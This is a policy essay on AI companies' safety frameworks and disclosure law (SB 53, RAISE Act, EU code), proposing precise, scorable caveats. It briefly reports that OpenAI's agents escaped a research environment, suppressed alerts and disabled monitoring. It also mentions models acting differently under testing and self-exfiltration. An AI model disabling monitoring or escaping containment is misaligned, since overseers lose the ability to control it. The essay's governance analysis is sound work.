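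One cautious word can make such a claim much harder to disprove. OpenAI's February system card describes its Codex agents as "intended to operate within isolated, secure environments". That sentence is about a customer product, not the research environment from which the agents escaped in July. But a similar sentence about the research environment would still have been true after the break-in, because OpenAI did intend to keep its agents inside.

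The suit also shows why lawyers might advise a company to admit less. Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. But he also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of the incidents it knew about, so saying nothing would not have protected the company.

Other authorities can use consumer law in the same way. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers while marketing it to the public, including children. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI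 and other developers. Consumer law covers far more statements than SB 53 does, but it is a poor way to enforce a promise about the future, because a company that breaks its framework has not necessarily deceived anyone if it intended to follow the framework when it made the promise.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows.

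The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI relies more on private reports to a regulator. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable models either way. Before signatories put such a model on the European market, they send the EU's AI Office a report that must justify why they judge the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Describing those conditions comes close to making a meaningful cautionary statement, because the company has to identify what could prove it wrong.

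The public sees much less than the AI Office does, in many cases at most a summary. But the European Commission has more power than California's Attorney General. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, including for giving it misleading information. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $900 million, 900 times California's maximum for one violation.

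### Are vaguer promises safer?

The main problem with SB 53 is that it punishes companies for breaking promises they were free not to make. Suppose one developer promises to publish a loss-of-control rating for every new model and forgets, while another promises to consider loss of control "where appropriate" and does nothing. Only the first has clearly violated its framework, although it may have done more to study the danger. The accusation about OpenAI's missing tiers was possible only because OpenAI had promised them.

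In February, Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law basically requires only that a company choose its own plan and be honest about whether it follows it. That criticism is fair when a company ignores a clear rule. But because the company chooses the plan, a cautious lawyer could make the next one harder to break.

The ban on misleading statements may have a similar effect. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the ban would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. One objected that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject. Another thought the ban would do more good than harm, provided the law also forced companies to give enough detail. SB 53 requires companies to address ten subjects but largely lets them decide how much detail to give.

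The evidence so far doesn't show that frameworks became vaguer after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's governance framework is more specific than its Preparedness Framework in at least one respect, because it includes tiers for loss of control. In February, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, but it blamed its competitors, not the law. In July it made its threshold for automated research narrower but also more precise. In its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind still promises only that it "may" engage outsiders, so the law has not eliminated empty wording.

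This evidence comes from three companies, all of which had other reasons to revise their documents. A better test would be to repeat SaferAI's scoring of twelve frameworks from 2025 and see whether the same companies now make more promises they could be caught breaking. The small fines may also have limited the law's effect, since $1 million gives a company little reason either to keep its promises or to weaken them.

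A clearer change is that OpenAI and Anthropic now have compliance documents separate from their voluntary ones. This could let a company keep ambitious goals in the voluntary document without risking a penalty each time it falls short. It could also leave the promises readers care about most in the voluntary document, which is harder to enforce.

The separation may not work, however. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description, whatever Anthropic calls it. If Anthropic broke that policy while following its compliance framework, the Attorney General could argue that both documents were binding. Even if a court disagreed, Anthropic could be liable for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, because the ban on such misleading statements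 applies to any document.

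## How can a caveat be written so that its author answers for it?

Under California's law, a vague promise is safer for a company than a precise one, so a company that wants people to believe its caveats has to choose to be precise. An accountable caveat lets an outsider check later whether the company was right and whether it did what it said. A complete one has seven parts: the claim it limits, the specific cause of doubt, a probability or range, the observation that would change the company's mind, what the company will then do, who decides, and a review date.

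### The seven parts

This constructed example is typical of the caveats in system cards:

> We cannot rule out that this model could carry out serious cyberattacks.

A constructed replacement with all seven parts might read:

> We judge that this model is below our Critical threshold for cyberattacks. We are unsure mainly because we stopped every test after 8 hours, when the model was still making progress in 3 of 20 attempts. By March 1, 2027, we will run 20 more attempts of up to 72 hours each and publish the results. We estimate a 15% chance that at least one will succeed without human help. If one does, we will treat the model as Critical and suspend all use of it outside the testing team until it has the safeguards we require at that level. The head of testing will decide whether each attempt succeeded, and an outside evaluator will publish its own count.

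The original sentence forbids nothing. Under the new one, the company can't skip the longer tests, keep the results private or go on using the model widely after a success. But it could still sell the model in January, before the tests finish. A reader who listed the company's options would notice this gap, and the company would need one more sentence to close it.

The caveat starts with a claim because a doubt that isn't about a specific claim can't turn out to be wrong. Knowing the cause of the doubt lets readers judge whether the caveat would apply equally well to another model, and what evidence would resolve the doubt. Longer tests would help here, but they would do little if the worry were that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

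The caveat needs a number because readers have taken a phrase like "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. A range will do if the company is less sure. Judge Easterbrook thought Baxter must have had such estimates in its files, and AI companies probably have them too.

The observation should be one that two evaluators would judge the same way. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers subject to European and Californian rules, gives a good example. A model reaches one of its cyber tiers when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it is "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The date is useful, but nothing that happens in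 2027 could show that "plausible" was wrong.

A company should choose its response before it knows an evaluation's result, because afterward a launch date may be close and the company will be strongly tempted to be lenient. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international standards for managing risk, and recommends that a company specify in advance what an evaluation can lead to, such as stronger safeguards, a withheld release or an end to development.

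Anthropic did something like this when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, so it promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for the next such model, Opus 4.6, in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company decided what "clearly" meant, but anyone could see whether it had published a report.

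Naming the decision-maker matters because so many conditions depend on judgment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as a good argument. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The extra check is sensible because a company will easily accept the argument that others will do it anyway. When a policy names the people who decide, a court or a journalist knows whom to question, even though naming them doesn't make them independent.

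Without a review date, a company can study a question indefinitely. METR's template calls for a full assessment of a developer's most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Ziosi and colleagues report that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, which would be far too slow for a caveat about a model.

### Rewriting a pause clause and a right to amend

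Promises about conduct need slightly different parts. A typical pause clause, again constructed, is:

> If a model poses an unacceptable risk, we may pause its development.

An accountable version might be:

> If a model takes over our test network without human help, we will pause its training within two days and keep it paused for at least 30 days. We will resume only after the board's safety committee has published its reasons for finding the safeguards adequate. The only exception is if an outside evaluator confirms that a competitor already has a model with this ability and weaker safeguards. We will announce any use of the exception within a week. The committee will review this rule by July 1, 2027.

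This rules out a pause of one afternoon, a restart on the chief executive's word alone, and an exception based on ignorance of what competitors are doing. It doesn't stop the company from training a new model by the same methods the next day, so a serious version would also have to cover successor models.

The clause contains no probability because the company controls whether it pauses. The company could still usefully estimate how likely it is to need the exception. If it put the chance at 70%, it would be admitting that its promise to pause will probably never bind it.

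The right to amend usually takes a form like this constructed one:

> This is a living document, and we may update it at any time.

A stricter version would be:

> We may change this policy. If a change would allow anything the current version forbids, we will publish the new text, a marked comparison and our reasons at least 60 days before it takes effect. The board must approve the change, and any director who votes against it may publish a dissent. The change will not apply to a model that has already reached a threshold under the current version. We may tighten a rule at any time. The board will review this clause every January.

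The company could no longer relax a rule and rely on the change the same day, or move a threshold just after a model had crossed it. The test of whether a change allows anything new also covers revisions that make one condition harder to meet and another easier, as Anthropic's May 2026 rewrite of its threshold for new biological weapons did. The company could still abandon the whole policy with two months' notice, but its staff, customers and regulators would have that time to object.

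### Scoring the probabilities

A published probability has little effect on a company unless someone later compares it with what happened. The usual method is the Brier rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

penalty = (p − o)²

A company that states a 5% probability gets a penalty of 0.95², or 0.9025, if the event happens and 0.05², or 0.0025, if it doesn't. A company that always states 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 either way.

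The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a company privately believes that the chance of an event is 20% but publishes 5%. Its average penalty, by its own estimate, is

0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825

If it published 20%, the average would be

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point gap between what the company believed and what it published. Overstating the chance by 15 points would carry the same penalty, so the rule also discourages companies from inflating their warnings to protect themselves.

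The rule works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose one company puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, another puts it at 1%, and the second is right. There is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, in which case the company that was wrong by a factor of ten will have a slightly better score. If a disaster happens, the score will come too late to be of much use.

Companies can instead forecast nearer events that bear on the same danger, such as whether a later test will cross a threshold, an outside reviewer will disagree with a rating, or someone will get past a filter. OpenAI's model Astra would have been a good subject for such a forecast. The company gave its first caveat on August 7. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* then added a second, that the model "may meet" the threshold, and on September 1 the company concluded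 that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI attached no number to either caveat, so nobody can score them. If it had said on August 7 that there was a 30% chance of reaching that conclusion by October, its penalty would have been 0.49, compared with 0.04 if it had said 80%. A single result proves little, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers would start to learn whether the events OpenAI rated at 30% happened about that often.

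But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold. A company that judges its own forecast could protect its score by delaying a test or grading it generously, so it is better to forecast an outsider's verdict. For instance, Anthropic could have published two probabilities with its August risk report: that METR would disagree with its "low" rating for automated research, and that METR would find that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its work. METR's November review would have settled both, because it agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic had understated the speedup.

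Even a good record on such questions supports only part of the argument. A company might predict its test results very well and still be wrong about how easily an attacker could use the ability being tested to cause a catastrophe.

### Change logs, marked comparisons and outside review

Anthropic already gives reasons for most changes to its policy, but readers need to check how it describes them. On its policy page in April, Anthropic wrote that neither of its two latest edits significantly changed the policy's substance. In the policy's change log, however, it conceded that one of them, the new definition of the threshold for automated research, involved "some substantive changes". A reader who relied on the web page would have had less reason to examine the new definition.

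A marked comparison, which shows deleted and added words, avoids this problem. As of May 2026, Anthropic's page listed one for each of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for the rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026, when the policy changed most. For a complete rewrite, a table matching each old promise with its replacement would be more useful, because a marked copy would be mostly crossed-out text.

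*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, written by an outsider in 2024, compared passages from the old and new policies. It pointed out that the new policy dealt only with security, while the old one had dealt with "containment", which was meant to cover a model copying itself out of the company's computers as well as thieves stealing it.

METR held itself to the same standard by publishing both versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix listing the differences. Readers could see which criticisms the changes had addressed.

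A log is also more useful if it records failures. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the previous version. These included finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of others. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems plausible for the three-day delay. But it responded partly by relaxing its rules, including the one on how often it had to test. Readers need to know about both the lapse and the rule change, because a company that loosens the rule after every breach will soon have no breaches to report.

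Anthropic's current policy requires the company either to keep to the descriptions of safeguards in its risk reports or to report any noteworthy departure, usually in the next report. This gives those descriptions some of the force of a promise, though readers may wait up to six months to learn of a departure.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days and lets them publish anything except confidential information. Reviewers also assess whether the redactions hide anything that matters to their disagreements with the company. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether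 its conclusions were right. GovAI welcomes the new reports and goals but points out that they still depend largely on the company's own reporting.

Advance notice is the easiest of these supports to provide, and the one that safety frameworks most clearly lack. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which changes the rules for its customers, came out on October 8 and took effect on November 12, so customers had five weeks to prepare. Anthropic can change its own safety policy, however, on the day it publishes the new text. Customers need notice because they may have to alter their products, but notice would also help people who rely on the safety policy, who can argue against a weaker rule more effectively before the company has acted on it. OpenAI gave a partial warning in August 2026, when it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but a draft of the new rules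 would have given critics more to respond to.

### A safe harbor for honest errors

The 1995 securities rule suggests a way to reward companies for writing better caveats. A law could protect a company that made a mistaken statement about catastrophic risk, but only if the statement came with a caveat that was specific, current and consistent with the company's internal evidence. This proposal is an inference from the rule and the cases about it, and it is closest to Brinker's test for meaningful warnings, which also depends on what the company knows.

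Suppose a developer states that its test environment is cut off from the internet, and it turns out not to be. The law would protect the developer if it had added that it last checked the connection on March 3 and had since changed the network software. The law would not protect it if it had added only that "no safeguard is perfect", or if it had given the specific caveat but one of its engineers had reported an open connection the day before.

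This would be stricter than the 1995 rule in two ways. Good warnings could not protect a statement the company knew to be false, and a company that gave no warning could not avoid liability just because nobody could prove what its executives knew. It would also be stricter than the good-faith exception in SB 53, which requires no caveat, so California's companies would gain nothing if the legislature only added the new protection to the existing law. Legislators would have to replace the exception or extend the new protection to other claims, such as those under consumer law.

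The condition about internal evidence would be the hardest to apply, because someone has to compare the caveat with the company's files. That kind of inquiry made the SEC's old Rule 175 nearly useless. An outside reviewer could make the comparison when the company publishes the statement, and a court could then presume the reviewer was right. METR did similar work when it received nonpublic evidence for its review of the Opus 4.6 report. But a reviewer sees only what the company chooses to show. A company that tests very little also has little evidence to contradict its caveats, so the law would have to require a minimum amount of testing too.

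The protection should also cover only the statement, not any harm the model causes. Two proposals from 2026 would increase liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026) drafted a model bill that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. One of its reasons is that developers use contracts to shift liability to businesses that can do little to test the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a plan that would require government tests before release but would not let the evaluator block a launch. The institute treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop. Narrow protection for honest statements is compatible with both proposals, as long as a company can't use it against people its model has injured.

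Such a law would probably have a modest effect, since even the more generous 1995 rule did little to encourage forecasts. Still, a company that already has the evidence could qualify by writing one good paragraph, so replacing SB 53's exception with this rule would add little work for honest companies.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) makes a different proposal under a similar name. It would protect independent researchers who look for flaws in AI systems in good faith, because companies implicitly threaten to ban them. This would also help readers of caveats, since the researchers could test some of a company's claims without its permission.

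### Would precise caveats mislead people or help attackers?

A figure such as 15% can look like a measurement when it is a few people's guess. A company can reduce this problem by explaining where the number came from. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies explain how they deal with uncertainty and why they chose numbers or words. For example, "15%, the median of 12 staff estimates that ranged from 3% to 40%" is plainly a guess, but it gives a reader more information than "we cannot rule out". The problem is worse for estimates of the catastrophe itself, because nobody has enough past cases to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. For those estimates, a company would do better to give a wide range and keep its precise figures for nearer events.

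Some causes of doubt would also help an attacker. If a company's filters miss dangerous requests in a particular language, the company can't responsibly name that language until it fixes the problem. It could publish the rest of the caveat, mark where it left something out, and give the full text to an outside reviewer, who would announce when the company had met the hidden condition.

Parts of this system already exist. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law would have let companies redact trade secrets and dangerous details if they briefly identified and justified each omission. Since July 2026, Anthropic's own policy has required it to disclose every redaction in a risk report. The statement about redactions in METR's report on four companies served a similar purpose.

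The same July revision also made internal checks somewhat weaker. Anthropic previously had to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance, but now it only has to share it with at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. The change leaves fewer people who could notice that a public caveat misdescribes the evidence.

### Would companies say less, or choose easy targets?

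A company that publishes no probabilities can't get a bad score, and its lawyers may prefer that. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. That is plausible for a careful company, which can use its records to show that it was careful, but a careless company has more reason to fear its records. California's use of OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit is unlikely to have reassured companies.

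Harsh reactions to every revision can also discourage ambitious promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy says he would have wanted a "far less ambitious" first version if he had assumed that people would treat any later change as a failure. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he argues, but not hard to change every policy for any reason. GovAI would similarly rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep, though it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

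Both points are fair, but outsiders can judge a change on its merits only if they have the reasons, the old text and some time, which is another argument for notice periods. Lawmakers could also discourage silence by requiring companies to include some parts of a caveat, as the European code does with statements of what could prove them wrong.

A company that does publish forecasts can still improve its score by choosing easy questions. This could happen with Anthropic's roadmap, which attaches a level of confidence to many of the company's safety goals. In February 2026, Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would finish an internal report on data retention by April 1, and it finished three days early. If "highly confident" meant 99%, the penalty would be only 0.0001, but most people would have expected the company to finish the report anyway. An even easier goal is to publish, by January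 15, 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to. Anthropic can miss that goal only by publishing neither.

Other goals were harder. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in its goal of matching its bug bounty participants, but met it almost three months early. In 24 comparisons, its automated system beat the best human entry 23 times and matched it once. Ten days before the first phase of a security project was due, Anthropic moved the deadline from May 15 to September 30. It also retired a goal on how its models follow their published principles. It did this 18 days after the target date, having tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended.

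Independent forecasters could help separate easy goals from hard ones by giving their own probabilities when the company sets a goal. If they and the company both say 99%, success earns the company no credit. If they say 40%, the company says 60% and the goal is met, their penalty is 0.36 and the company's is 0.16. That is some evidence that the company understands its own work better than outsiders do.

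The scoring also needs a rule for goals that Anthropic postpones or retires. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal only because it can't meet it, and it gave reasons for both changes. It removed the security project's deadline because it had put those resources into a different security goal, which may well have been the right decision. A stricter rule would count any postponed or retired goal as a miss unless an outside reviewer agreed with the reason.
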